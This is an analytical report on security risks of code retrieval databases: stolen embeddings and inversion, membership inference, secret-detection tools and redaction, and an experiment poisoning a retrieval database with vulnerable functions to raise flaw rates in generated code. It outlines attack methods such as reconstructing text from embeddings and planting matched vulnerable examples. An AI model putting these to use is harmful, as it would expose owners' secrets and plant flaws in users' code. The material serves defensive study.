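### Stolen embeddings

Bodea and colleagues, who reviewed 72 papers, warn against some builders' belief that embeddings are safe to store anywhere because a list of numbers is unreadable. They also name badly configured databases as an overlooked danger. They found few proposals for protecting embeddings and none for protecting the original text that databases store alongside them, even though a thief could read that text without decoding anything.

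When a company keeps its code in-house but another firm hosts the index, a thief who steals only the embeddings may still be able to reconstruct text from them. This is called embedding inversion. An embedding model always gives the same text the same numbers, so a thief who knows the model can guess a text, compute its embedding, compare it with the stolen one, and improve the guess. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues automated this in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), recovering 92% of 32-token passages exactly.

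Their passages were short and in ordinary language. A whole function is longer, and a random key has no pattern to guess from, so recovering a key exactly is probably much harder. Public code could make it easier. If a script has been published with its password replaced, a thief can insert candidate passwords, compute an embedding for each version, and look for one that matches the stolen embedding. In principle this would reveal a common password, but there are too many possible long random keys to try. Removing the secret before computing the embedding keeps it out of both the embedding and the stored text.

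### Memorised training data

A model can also reproduce confidential material without a retrieval database. *CodexLeaks* (2023), by Niu, Mirza and colleagues, examined Codex, the OpenAI model behind the original GitHub Copilot. The researchers wrote prompts to draw out personal information, and 43 of the prompts (about 8%) produced a leak. They had no access to the training data, so they used GitHub search and human review to check which outputs were real.

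With retrieval, an attacker has less reason to doubt the output. He et al. report that the models they tested repeated only entries that were in the prompt. When they ran the attack on the same models without a database, they recovered 0% of the entries, although the test data was public and some of it may have been in the training data. This confirms that the leaked text came from the database. The test doesn't rule out that the models had memorised some entries, because the attack asks a model to repeat its input, and without retrieval the input contained no entries.

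A model may copy retrieved text more accurately if it also saw that text in training. In the 2024 study by Qi and colleagues, Llama 2 models copied retrieved passages from the Harry Potter novels more accurately than recent Wikipedia articles. The smallest model's ROUGE-L score, out of 100, was 93 for the novels and 80 for the articles. The researchers suspect that the models had seen the novels in training. Models have probably also seen much popular public code in training, so they may copy it from a database more accurately than the tests on medical data suggest.

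### Whether public material can leak

A database built only from public repositories leaks nothing through files that are still online and that their owners meant to publish. Anyone can already read those files, and an attacker can download a repository much faster than a model can recite it. Attackers also watch GitHub closely, as Truffle Security's decoy key showed.

A retrieval database built from public code can still expose confidential files that their owners have since withdrawn. It may be one of the few places that still supplies them, as when Copilot returned code that GitHub had already removed. Many deleted passwords still work, and private code, unlike a password, can't be revoked. Forks and archives also keep copies of some withdrawn code, such as Claude Code's source, which people copied thousands of times. They are much less likely to have a small company's repository that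 was public for an afternoon.

People also argue that an index makes scattered secrets easy to find. This matters less for professional attackers, who already scan GitHub and can recognise most service keys by their format. A dense retriever finds code by what the code does, so it could help them find material with no fixed format, such as plain passwords and internal documents. The neighbourhood search that He and colleagues used might also lead from one file to others in the same project, but they tested it on medical conversations and emails, not code.

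The objection no longer applies to the whole database once a company adds its own code to the index. GitGuardian found secrets far more often in internal repositories than in public ones. The public material also does not hide the private material well. He et al. mixed their medical conversations with Wikipedia text to test whether the extra documents would protect them. The attack recovered 44.2% of the private entries when there was one public document for every five private ones, and 33.5% when there were equal numbers. The mixture made almost no difference in the first 100 queries.

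The operator of a retrieval database also redistributes leaked files, often without the original author's name or licence. The owner of a leaked file then has to deal with the operator as well as whoever posted the file and the site that hosted it, but has no easy way of knowing that the operator is handing out copies. The operator may not know that the database contains leaked material either, since Bodea and colleagues note that datasets scraped from the internet may contain private information without their compilers realising it.

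Owners of confidential documents can sometimes use membership inference to test whether a particular document is in a database. Arzanipour and colleagues define the test as a game. A coin flip decides whether to use a document from the database or one from outside it. The tester sees the document and the system's answer to a query, then guesses where the document came from. Membership is private if no tester can do noticeably better than chance. An attacker can use the same test to confirm that a company's stolen code is in the database before trying to extract it.

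## Finding and redacting secrets and personal data

A builder who wants to remove secrets before indexing has to find them first, and every detector makes two kinds of error: it misses real secrets, and it flags harmless strings. Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct. Recall is the share of real cases that it finds. Many studies combine the two in an F1 score, which is low if either of them is low:

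$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The same measures apply to detectors of personal data, such as names and email addresses.

### Patterns for known key formats

Many services issue keys in a fixed format, so a detector can search for them with a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings. Amazon's cloud access keys often start with `AKIA`. Keys from the payment company Stripe start with `sk` or `pk`, followed by `test` or `live`, and the usual regular expression for them requires 10 to 32 letters or digits after this prefix.

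That expression also matches `sk_live_` followed by a row of ones, an obvious dummy. Basak, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools*, found this and other causes of error in samples of false alarms and missed secrets from nine scanners. Looser patterns caused more errors. One scanner, Whispers, treated any string ending in "key" or "token" as a secret, so it flagged `testkey`. It also missed lines such as `api_key="..."`, where the word comes before the value.

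Scanners that rely on patterns find only the secret formats that someone has written a rule for. When Basak and colleagues tested TruffleHog, it had no rules for keys from two services, IGDB and Mashape. New services create the same problem. In 2025, GitGuardian found 113,000 leaked keys for the AI company DeepSeek, which it cites as an example of the delay before protection covers a new provider. GitGuardian added 105 detectors that year.

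### Entropy

Passwords and many tokens have no fixed format, but random strings use a wider spread of characters than words do. Shannon entropy measures that spread in bits per character:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the string made up by character *i*. The word `password` has eight characters. The letter "s" makes up a quarter of them, and six other letters make up an eighth each:

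$$H=\tfrac{1}{4}\times 2+6\times\tfrac{1}{8}\times 3=2.75$$

In the invented key `q7Zx9Lm2Kd4Tv8Rb`, all 16 characters are different:

$$H=16\times\tfrac{1}{16}\times 4=4$$

A detector with a threshold of 3.5 would flag the key and ignore the word.

The score depends heavily on length, because a string of *n* characters can score at most log₂ *n*. A password of 11 characters or fewer therefore never reaches 3.5, however random it is, while a long phrase easily does. Basak and colleagues compare the phrase `ThisIsAReallyLongString` with a 47-character string that looks like a key. The formula gives 4.09 for the phrase and 4.12 for the key, so no threshold could usefully separate them. (The paper prints almost the same two values the other way round, probably by mistake.)

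Entropy also can't distinguish secrets from harmless random strings. Basak and colleagues found many alarms that were only commit identifiers.

### Surrounding context

A detector can check the words near a suspicious string. A key for the sports app Strava consists of 40 lowercase letters and digits, and so does a Git commit identifier. Some scanners therefore report such a string only if the word "strava" appears within 40 characters of the string.

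Searching for a service's name near a possible secret can wrongly flag ordinary text that mentions the service. TruffleHog flagged `add-a-file-using-the-` as a GitLab token because it had the right length and appeared in the web address of a GitLab help page. Nearby text can also help rule out a secret. For example, "sha" or "md5" suggests that the string is a hash, a fingerprint that a program computes from data.

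### Trained classifiers and language models

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples what secrets and the text around them look like. A recent one is OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues described in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026). It gives each token one of 33 labels. One marks ordinary text, and the others mark the beginning, inside, end or whole of an item in one of eight categories, which include secrets, names, email addresses and phone numbers. A decoding step then chooses the most likely consistent sequence of labels, so that no item ends before it begins. Users can adjust this step to flag more or less text. The model runs on a laptop, so a company can scan confidential code without sending it to anyone.

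De Bourcy and colleagues used about 3,500 short artificial texts to test how much the filter depends on context. Some texts had a clue before the sensitive item, such as "this is my home landline number", some had one after it, and some had none. The filter found 71% of secrets when the clue came first, 42% when it came afterwards and 36% when there was none.

Splitting a file can separate a secret from the text that helps identify it, so a database builder should scan whole files before splitting them. Privacy Filter accepts up to 128,000 tokens at a time, enough for nearly any source file.

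General language models can also judge whether a candidate string is a secret. Rahman, Wahab and colleagues (2025), in *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, tested this on strings that 761 patterns had matched in public repositories. They gave a model each string with a 200-character window of the surrounding code. GPT-4o scored an F1 of 84% without examples and 94% with several. Meta's small Llama 3.1 model scored 98.5% after further training on 24,000 labelled candidates. It flagged 4 of 1,500 harmless strings and missed 37 of 1,500 secrets.

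These scores cover only the second step, because the patterns had selected every test item and so the test contained no secrets that the patterns miss. The source data has 15,084 real secrets but only 4,457 different ones, so the retrained model had probably seen some of the test secrets during training. GPT-4o was not retrained on this data, so its 94% is the more reliable score. Both models are old, and newer ones may well do better.

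### Testing whether a key works

Some scanners test a key by sending the service a harmless request, such as one for the account's name. Truffle Security's scanner did this with the secrets in Common Crawl. A key that works is certainly real, so the method produces almost no false alarms.

A company can test its own keys, but testing a stranger's key means signing in to that stranger's account. Many countries, including the United States and Britain, have laws against unauthorised access to computers, and a person who publishes a key by accident has not authorised anyone to use it. One harmless request might not break such a law, but a database builder who tests millions of entries would take that legal risk many times.

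Testing whether a key works raises ethical problems even where the law allows it. A test can set off the owner's alarms or use up a paid allowance. If the scanner guesses the service wrongly, it sends the secret to the wrong company. The builder also ends up with a list of working keys, which a thief would value. Basak and colleagues recommend that scanner vendors work with the services that issue keys to verify them. A service can look up a key in its own records without signing in.

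Many secrets can't be tested from outside. A database password may work only inside a company's network, and a private key doesn't show which server accepts it. GitGuardian says that prioritizing secrets by validity alone misses 46% of critical ones, partly because many critical secrets belong to less common services and because generic secrets, such as passwords, cause about half of all incidents. GitGuardian has a commercial interest in a high figure, but its basic point is sound. A failed test shows only that the key did not work from that place at that time, so the builder should still remove it.

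### How well scanners did in tests

Basak and colleagues ran their nine scanners on SecretBench, a collection of 818 public repositories with hand-checked secrets. The table shows five of the nine. Recall here means the share of distinct secrets that a scanner found at least once in the repository.

| Scanner | Alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's secret scanner | 1,721 | 75% | 36% |
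| Gitleaks | 45,932 | 46% | 88% |
| Commercial tool (unnamed) | 86,607 | 25% | 48% |
| TruffleHog | 90,982 | 6% | 52% |
| SpectralOps | 1,547,994 | 0.3% | 67% |

These versions of the scanners are from around the beginning of 2023, and their developers have changed them since. None had both high precision and high recall. Gitleaks missed 556 secrets, and TruffleHog found at least 334 of those. Together, the two would have found about 95% of the secrets, but they would also have produced TruffleHog's many false alarms.

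SecretBench contains only strings that matched one of 761 patterns, which favours scanners that use patterns. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (Biringa and Kul, 2025) lists results for another benchmark, Samsung's CredData, which has 4,583 real credentials in 19.5 million lines. More than half of these credentials are passwords or generic secrets, whereas 92% of the secrets in SecretBench are private keys, API keys or authentication tokens. Gitleaks found 88% of the secrets in SecretBench but 24% of the credentials in CredData. A builder reading a scanner's recall figure should therefore check what kinds of secret the test contained.

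Among established scanners, CredSweeper performed best on the CredData benchmark, with a precision of 92% and a recall of 81%. It applies patterns first, then filters such as entropy, then a machine learning model. Samsung develops both CredSweeper and CredData, so the scanner may perform better on this benchmark than on other code.

Biringa and Kul report an average F1 of 97% for their own classifier, which uses GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The classifier has labels for eight types of credential but no "harmless" label, so the score appears to measure how well it sorts known credentials into types. It isn't comparable with the scanners' scores, which measure how well they find credentials in ordinary code.

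### Why most alarms can be false

Secrets are rare, so even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms. Suppose 0.1% of a database's 10 million entries contain a secret, which is about the share of web pages on which Truffle Security found working secrets. A detector that has 80% recall and wrongly flags 1% of harmless entries would flag 8,000 of the 10,000 entries with secrets, along with 99,900 harmless ones.

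| | With a secret | Without a secret |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,000 | 99,900 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 9,890,100 |

$$\text{precision}=\frac{8{,}000}{8{,}000+99{,}900}\approx 7\%$$

A person who spent one minute on each alarm would need about 1,800 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work.

A second detector can filter out most false alarms. If the retrained Llama model made errors at the same rates as in the test by Rahman and colleagues, it would keep about 7,800 of the 8,000 real secrets and only about 270 of the false alarms, raising precision to 97%. The model took 0.19 seconds per candidate on one high-end graphics card, so checking the 107,900 alarms would take about six hours, compared with 22 days for all 10 million entries.

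The second detector can't recover the 2,000 secrets that the first one missed, so the first should favour recall even if it produces many false alarms. The second can remove most of those. The 97% precision is probably optimistic, because real false alarms may be harder to recognise than those in the benchmark.

Precision also matters less if a program acts on the alarms without human review. Deleting every flagged entry in the example would remove about 1.1% of the database.

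### What BigCode did

BigCode, an open research collaboration led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, built The Stack, a very large dataset of public code for training models. The collaboration published unusually detailed accounts of how it removed secrets and personal data. A retrieval database built from bulk copies of repositories also needs this cleaning.

For the first attempt, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (*SantaCoder*, 2023) used detect-secrets, an open-source tool that combines pattern matching with entropy checks. They added filters to discard probable hashes and readable strings such as file paths. To avoid corrupting code, they left keys in place in any file that mentioned "sha" or "hash" on more than 2% of its lines.

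On 400 hand-labelled files, the system detected keys with almost 80% precision and slightly above 50% recall. The files contained only 34 keys, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 70%. The researchers had also used detect-secrets to help choose the files, which probably inflated the measured recall.

Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023), in *StarCoder*, then trained their own detector. They paid 1,399 people in 35 countries to label sensitive items in 12,000 files of about 50 lines each. These workers marked 22,950 items, but only 308 were keys. The team trained a small model on about two thirds of the files and tested it on the rest. The scores for keys were:

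| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns from the first attempt | 4% | 49% | 7% |
| Trained model | 60% | 53% | 57% |
| Trained model with extra examples | 62% | 81% | 70% |

The patterns had almost 80% precision in the earlier test but under 4% in this one. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to false alarms in languages such as Go and C#, which were scarce in the earlier test files. A builder should therefore test a detector on the languages the database will contain.

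The extra examples came from 18,000 more files, which two older models labelled. Many of the strings they marked as keys or passwords were neither, so the team kept only those with a word such as "key", "auth" or "pwd" in the preceding 100 characters. This raised recall from 53% to 81%, but it may have trained the detector to rely on such words, which would make keys without one nearby harder to find.

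The final model's results for other items varied widely, with F1 scores of 98% for email addresses, 82% for passwords and only 61% for usernames, which the team left unredacted. Pattern matching alone scored 97% for email addresses, so a builder hardly needs a trained model for those. The workers marked more names in licence notices than elsewhere in the code, and authors usually put their names in such notices on purpose. The model could not reliably tell these names from others, so the team treated them all alike. Redaction therefore probably removed many authors' names from their own licence notices. A retrieval database that needs to credit authors should store the licence and author separately.

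The team ran the detector on 815 GB of data, which took 800 GPU-hours. They replaced names, email addresses, keys and passwords with placeholders, and IP addresses with invented ones. Based on its test scores, the detector would have missed about one key in five. More than a third of the strings it marked as keys would have been harmless, although the team added rules before the full run to discard very short or readable strings.

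Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) reused this detector unchanged for the next version of the dataset, The Stack v2, but redacted different items depending on the source. In source code they redacted passwords along with the other items. In software documentation they redacted only names, keys and email addresses, so a password in a setup guide would have stayed. Many retrieval databases contain large amounts of documentation, so their builders should scan it for passwords too.

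Newer detectors appear to be better. On part of CredData, Privacy Filter had a precision of 75% and a recall of 96.5%, compared with 62% and 81% for BigCode's final detector on its own test files. The test files differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. De Bourcy and colleagues also counted tokens, so a long private key affects their scores far more than a short password. When they required the detector to mark the exact start and end of each secret, the F1 fell from 84% to 62%. In redaction, an error of a few characters may leave part of the secret in place.

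CredSweeper had higher precision and lower recall on the same benchmark, so it is probably the better choice if people review the alarms. Privacy Filter suits a builder who removes flagged material automatically, although its scores come from OpenAI's own tests.

### Redacting, dropping the entry or dropping the repository

Redaction keeps the useful part of an entry, such as the rest of the log-download script. The placeholder should be obvious, so that if a model copies it into new code, the programmer sees that something is missing. An invented IP address, such as those BigCode used, looks real and can remain in the new program unnoticed.

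Redacting a password that was written directly into code still leaves an example of an insecure practice (CWE-798), which a model may copy. Replacing the password with code that reads it from outside the program would avoid this, but the database builder would need a different replacement for each programming language.

False alarms also damage redacted code. If a script checks a download against a known hash and the detector mistakes the hash for a key, the redacted script no longer works. Ben Allal and colleagues left some files unredacted for this reason.

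Dropping an entry that contains a secret avoids broken examples and removes any part of the secret that the detector failed to mark. Few entries are lost if the builder drops only those with keys or passwords, but more are lost if the builder drops those with personal data too. The first BigCode detector flagged a key, an email address or an IP address in 3.6 million of 64 million Python, Java and JavaScript files, or 5.7%. Redaction is better for email addresses because the code around them is usually harmless.

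Whichever method the builder chooses, they need to find every copy of a secret. The real secrets in SecretBench appeared an average of 3.4 times each. TruffleHog found 52% of the distinct secrets at least once but only 31% of all the copies. Splitting files with a sliding window creates more copies because the blocks overlap. After a detector finds a secret, the builder should search the whole database for the exact string. This search is quick and doesn't rely on the detector to recognize each copy.

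Dropping the whole repository makes sense when the secret suggests that the owner never meant to publish any of it, as with the leaked CISA repository. As a general rule, however, it removes too much code. By GitGuardian's count, a company that applied the rule to its own code would lose about a third of its repositories. BigCode dropped repositories when their owners asked, removing 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations for the second version of The Stack.

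Dropping entries that contain keys or passwords is a reasonable default for public code, since similar examples are usually easy to find. Redaction is usually better for a company's own code, which is harder to replace, and the company can also revoke the key.

### What detectors miss

Some secrets are described in ordinary sentences. For example, an instruction file for a coding agent might say, "Sign in to the log server as 'deploy'; the passphrase is the street of our first office and the year we moved in." This line matches no key pattern, its words have low entropy, and it contains no credential that a scanner could test. But a colleague could work out the passphrase, and so could an agent with access to the company's documents.

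Privacy Filter had trouble with less extreme cases. It found 67% of the items when De Bourcy and colleagues wrote out digits as words, and 63% when they put unusual spaces inside the items. They also tested texts that introduced a code word for an account number and gave the number later. The filter found fewer of these numbers as the distance between the two grew. Most of these examples were personal data, but a password could appear in the same ways.

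Instructions for agents are increasingly common. A skill is a package of written instructions and scripts that teaches an agent a task, and people usually share skills through Git repositories. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* examined 17,022 skills from a public marketplace and found that 520 (3.1%) exposed credentials. In 107 of those (0.6% of the sample), the developer had written a credential directly into the skill.

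That figure may be too low. Before looking for credentials in the scripts, the researchers removed comments, documentation strings and code blocks inside documentation, and they discarded matches that looked like examples. This reduced false alarms, but a developer can paste a working key into any of those places, and a retrieval database would index it along with everything else.

A secret detector would find nothing in most of the other skills. The most common fault was a script that printed credentials while it ran, often left over from debugging. The agent's software captures this output and passes it to the language model, so anyone who can question the agent may be able to get the credential. The file contains no key, only a line that prints one, so finding the fault requires analysis of what the code does. If a retriever returns that line as an example, a program written from it may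 print its user's key too. The researchers judged that 76% of the 520 cases could be found only by reading the instructions and the code together.

Companies that index more than code face a similar problem. GitGuardian reports that 28% of the secret incidents it found inside organisations came entirely from outside code repositories, in tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence. These incidents were 13% more likely to be critical than those in code. People using these tools tend to write passwords in the middle of a conversation, and the text that shows a string is a password may be several messages away.

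After developers removed credentials from their skills, the researchers still found the same credentials in more than 50 forks. A detector that recognises a credential will also flag it in the forks, but if it misses the credential in the original, it will also miss it in exact copies.

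## How vulnerable public code affects generated code

Copying also preserves security flaws. If a project lists the zlib compression library as a dependency, a package manager records the version and can offer an update when zlib's developers fix a flaw. A project that pastes zlib's source files into its own repository gets no such update, because nothing links the copy to the original. The developers of PointCloudLibrary, software for processing 3D scans, pasted in zlib this way, and the zlib flaw CVE-2016-9840 stayed in their copy for nearly nine years.

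In *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source*, He, Mockus and colleagues (2026) searched for identical files in different public projects and examined 690,500 cases of copying. Only 4.3% of the copies recorded the file's source, and only 2.0% recorded a verifiable version. In a wider search, they found 17,314 commits that copied files with a known CVE. About 80% of these involved flaws of high or critical severity, and the researchers put the adoption rate for the original project's fixes between 47% and 84%.

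Forks also inherit flaws. PANDA, a tool for analysing running programs, began as a fork of the emulator QEMU and has developed separately for more than a decade. QEMU's developers fixed CVE-2019-13164, but PANDA never incorporated the fix. Vulnerability databases usually cover only the repository named in the CVE, so they omitted PANDA.

Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues (2025), in *Did You Forkget It?*, searched Software Heritage, a public archive of more than 5 billion commits, for forks that had inherited known flaws. They started from 7,162 repositories with such flaws and automatically identified 2.2 million forks that might be affected. They then checked 195 cases of severe flaws in popular forks by hand and judged 135 (69%) to be real. Many of the 2.2 million forks are probably short-lived personal copies that nobody runs, but a database builder may still collect them.

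These searches rely on identical files or a shared history. *VulCoCo* (2025) describes a search for copies of vulnerable code that developers have since edited. The researchers sent 400 fixes to 284 projects, and maintainers accepted 75. Acceptance is good evidence that a flaw was real, but many maintainers don't respond, so an ignored fix may still address a real flaw.

### Matching files to their later versions

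A database builder can check whether someone has already fixed a file without analysing the code. Git identifies the contents of each file by a hash that changes if even one character changes. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) looked up the hash of every file in a dataset in World of Code, a research archive with more than 26 billion file versions from public repositories. A file had a newer version if any commit in any project had replaced that exact file. They counted the change as a bug fix if the commit message contained a word such as "fix" or "bug", and as a fix for a known vulnerability if it contained a CVE number.

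Identical files have identical hashes, so when one project fixes a flawed file, the method identifies the flaw in every exact copy of the old version. If one project had repaired its pasted zlib file, the method would flag the identical unrepaired file in PointCloudLibrary.

The researchers tested this on The Stack v2, BigCode's dataset of public code, which has 583 million different files, and on a cleaned and deduplicated subset of 87 million. Their headline percentages have different denominators:

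| Finding | Full dataset | Cleaned subset | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a newer version | 17.3% | 10.2% | all files |
| Newer version is a bug fix | 17.3% | 14.4% | files with a newer version |
| Bug fix mentions a CVE | 2.36% | 1.88% | files with a bug fix |
| Never modified | 58% | 53% | all files |

The first two figures for the full dataset are the same only by coincidence. Multiplying them shows that about 3% of all files have a later bug fix. The third figure, 2.36%, is the share of those files whose later fix was for a known CVE, so about 0.07% of all files, or one in 1,400, have such a fix. Misreading the 2.36% as a share of the whole dataset would make the rate more than 30 times too high.

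Jahanshahi and Mockus also counted every file with a known CVE in the cleaned subset, instead of estimating from a sample. They found 19,944 such files, or one in 4,400, covering 6,947 different CVEs.

The full count also provides a check on the sampled figures. The researchers took the bug-fix and CVE shares from a sample of one commit in 128, and wrote that readers could multiply the sample's counts by 128. For the cleaned subset, this gives about 97,000 files with a known CVE, nearly five times the true number, probably because many commits replace a widely copied file, which then appears in the sample repeatedly. Multiplying the percentages gives about 24,000, which is much closer, so the 0.07% for the full dataset is probably only a little high.

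Most of the newer versions were available when BigCode compiled the dataset. Half of the commits that replaced a file were made before about June 2020, and BigCode released The Stack v2 in 2024.

### What the version histories miss

The method finds only flaws that someone has fixed and described. Developers often fix a vulnerability without giving its CVE number in the commit message, and many flaws never receive a number. The hash also fails to match edited copies. If a project pasted in a flawed file, changed one comment and never touched it again, the edited file has no newer version and appears up to date.

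The 58% of files that nobody modified are a larger gap, because a file without a later version cannot have a later fix. Jahanshahi and Mockus suggest that such files are mostly little used and of lower quality, although they say this inference is untested. Some are probably short, correct programs that needed no changes. In either case, the lack of a later fix is not evidence that a file is safe.

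The method also produces false alarms. It treats every file that a CVE fix changed as vulnerable, which would include tests and change logs edited in the same commit. When the researchers examined 20 randomly chosen bug-fix commits, three were not clearly bug fixes. They did not do a similar check on a sample of the CVE matches.

One file in 4,400 is therefore best read as a rough lower limit on the share of flawed code. The true share is unknown and may be many times higher.

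Copying also makes it harder to look up flaws by project. About 15% of the files in The Stack v2 appeared in more than one project, and for 67% of these, the dataset recorded a project other than the one that first published the file. A builder who searches for CVEs under the recorded project would miss those listed under the original one, but could still find the flawed file by its hash if the copy is exact.

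### An experiment with flawed examples

The figures for The Stack show how often flawed files occur, but not how those files affect new code. To measure this, Lin and colleagues used both the vulnerable and the repaired versions of their 12,053 functions. The functions cover 236 types of weakness and are written in C (6,956), Java (2,810), Python (1,777) and C++ (510).

Each test request was a description of one function. If the function had no descriptive comment, a language model wrote the description from the repaired version. The researchers checked 100 descriptions per language by hand and judged 86% of them accurate.

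The clean database held only the repaired versions. The researchers then added vulnerable functions in one of two ways:

- **The attacker knows the request.** The researchers added the one to nine vulnerable functions that best matched it. They chose these with a different embedding model from the one in the system, because a real attacker wouldn't know which model the system used.
- **The attacker doesn't know the request.** The researchers sorted the functions into groups of similar ones and picked the most typical in each group. For each function they picked, they added the most similar vulnerable function.

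The system usually gave the model one retrieved example. The vulnerability rate is the share of generated programs that another language model judged vulnerable. The table shows the rates when the attacker knew the request and added one vulnerable function.

| Model | Dense, clean | Dense, one flawed function added | Keyword, clean | Keyword, one flawed function added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 42% | 27% | 30% |
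| Llama 3 (8B) | 18% | 34% | 22% | 28% |
| CodeLlama (13B) | 29% | 48% | 27% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 (16B) | 25% | 44% | 28% | 33% |

With the dense retriever, rates rose by 16 to 19 percentage points. Adding eight more vulnerable functions raised them by only another 3 to 6 points.

The keyword retriever led to smaller rises because it seldom selected the added function. It returned a vulnerable example for 5% of requests, compared with 38% for the dense retriever. The keyword retriever was also poor at finding useful code, so the smaller rises are no reason to prefer it. It ranked the right function first for 14% of requests, compared with 79% for the dense retriever. Code that models wrote using its results scored 0.16 to 0.24 out of 1 for similarity to the repaired function, compared with 0.60 to 0.77 with the dense retriever.

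The vulnerable examples can't fully explain some of the keyword retriever's results. With nine vulnerable functions added, the retriever returned one of them for 7% of requests, yet the vulnerability rate rose by 11 points for Llama 3 and 10 points for CodeLlama. Even if every one of those examples had led to a newly vulnerable program, they would explain at most 7 points of the rise. The rest must have another cause, such as inconsistent judging, so small differences in this experiment are weak evidence of an effect.

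An attacker who doesn't know the request has to add far more code. With the dense retriever, adding 2,410 vulnerable functions, equal to 20% of the original database, raised CodeLlama's rate from 29% to 36% and GPT-4o's from 26% to 32%. Adding one vulnerable function for every original function raised the rates to 52% and 47%.

Adding vulnerable functions to the database barely changed how closely the generated code resembled the repaired function. CodeLlama's similarity score was 0.77 with the clean database and 0.75 with one vulnerable function added. A builder who tests only whether the system produces the right kind of code would probably not notice the flaws.

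### What "48% of generated code" means

Lin and colleagues report that up to 48% of generated code was vulnerable with a single poisoned example in the database. That rate was for CodeLlama with the dense retriever. The judge flagged 29% of CodeLlama's programs when the database was clean, so the poisoned example added 19 percentage points.

"A single poisoned example" means one for each request. The researchers poisoned the database separately for each of the 12,053 requests, using the vulnerable function that best matched that request. The result therefore doesn't mean that one bad entry in a large database can corrupt half of the code the system writes. An attacker who wanted to affect every request in the test would need many thousands of entries, as would the attacker who doesn't know the requests.

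The experiment also needed a vulnerable function that closely matched each request. Lin and colleagues could supply one because their dataset consists of real flaws. An attacker can also write matching functions, as Gadey and colleagues did.

Accidental flaws in public code are much rarer than the vulnerable examples in the experiment, but the results allow a rough estimate of their effect. With the dense retriever, 38% of requests received a vulnerable example, and the share of generated programs that the judge flagged as vulnerable rose by 16 to 19 percentage points. That is four or five additional flagged programs for every ten vulnerable examples retrieved. At that ratio, the share would rise by about half a point if one retrieved example in 100 were vulnerable. It would rise by about 0.01 points if one in 4,400 were, which is the rate of files with known CVEs in the cleaned subset of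 The Stack.

The effect could be much larger if unreported flaws are common, or if the database contains many old versions of code. Flaws are also unevenly spread. For example, a request for C code that reads compressed files is more likely to retrieve an old copy of zlib than the average request is to retrieve code with any known flaw.

### How an imperfect judge changes the results

Lin and colleagues used a language model as the judge because they had too many programs to review by hand, and standalone functions are hard to compile and analyse with ordinary tools. A judge that makes mistakes changes the measured rate. Let *p* be the true share of vulnerable programs, *s* the share of vulnerable programs that the judge flags, and *f* the share of safe programs that it flags by mistake. Then

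$$\text{observed}=s\,p+f\,(1-p)$$

and solving for the true share gives

$$p=\frac{\text{observed}-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose the judge flags 80% of vulnerable programs and 20% of safe ones, so *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.2. It would report a vulnerability rate of 20% even if every program were safe. The corrected rates for the dense retriever are:

| Model | Observed, clean | Observed, flawed function added | Corrected, clean | Corrected, flawed function added |
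|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 29% | 48% | 15% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 42% | 10% | 37% |

False alarms inflate the measured rates for the clean database, because most of the programs there are safe. They also shrink the difference between the two conditions. The observed rise is the true rise multiplied by *s* − *f*, which is 0.6 here, so an observed rise of 19 points would correspond to a true rise of about 32.

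These values of *s* and *f* are illustrative, but they are close to what Lin and colleagues measured. When they ran the judge on the vulnerable and repaired versions of the functions in their dataset, it flagged 72–80% of the vulnerable versions, depending on the language. Its precision implies that it also flagged about 12–19% of the repaired ones. The researchers also reviewed 81 to 95 of GPT-4o's programs in each language by hand, and agreed with the judge on 72% of the C++ programs and 84% of the Python programs.

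However, a true rise of 32 points is hard to believe. The retriever returned a vulnerable example for 38% of requests, and on the corrected figures, 15% of programs would have been vulnerable anyway. If that 15% applies equally to all requests, vulnerable examples could add at most 85% of 38 points, or about 32 points, so nearly every vulnerable example would have had to lead to a vulnerable program.

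More likely, the judge raised more false alarms when the retriever returned vulnerable examples. It checked each program for particular flaws, using short descriptions that a language model had written from the repairs. For a program based on a clean example, it checked only for the flaw in the original version of the requested function. If the code generator had also received a vulnerable example, the judge checked for that example's flaw as well, which gave it a second chance to raise a false alarm. If this increased *f* from 0.2 to 0.3, CodeLlama's corrected rate with a flawed function added would be 36% instead of 47%, and the true rise would be 21 points.

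Because the judge checked only for particular flaws, the rates measure how often a program repeated a flaw from the dataset. The total share of vulnerable programs may be higher.

### Similarity, number of examples, language and type of flaw

Lin and colleagues found higher vulnerability rates when the retrieved example was more similar to the request. When the attacker knew the request, the average rate rose from 28% for the least similar examples to 53% for the most similar. They suggest, plausibly, that a model copies an example more faithfully when it closely matches the request. But the most similar examples were also far more likely to be vulnerable (42%, against 8% for the least similar), because the researchers had chosen the vulnerable functions to match the requests. At the rate estimated above, four or five additional flagged programs for every ten vulnerable examples, this difference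 alone would account for 14 to 17 of the 25 points. Similarity itself probably raises the rate too, but by less than the full 25 points.

Giving the model three examples instead of one raised the average rate from 46% to 49% with the dense retriever and a known request. Lin and colleagues describe this 3-point rise as a 6.5% increase, which is relative to the original rate. The rise was small even though the average prompt contained about 1.3 vulnerable examples instead of 0.4. The first example may cause most of the harm, or safe examples next to a vulnerable one may partly offset it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

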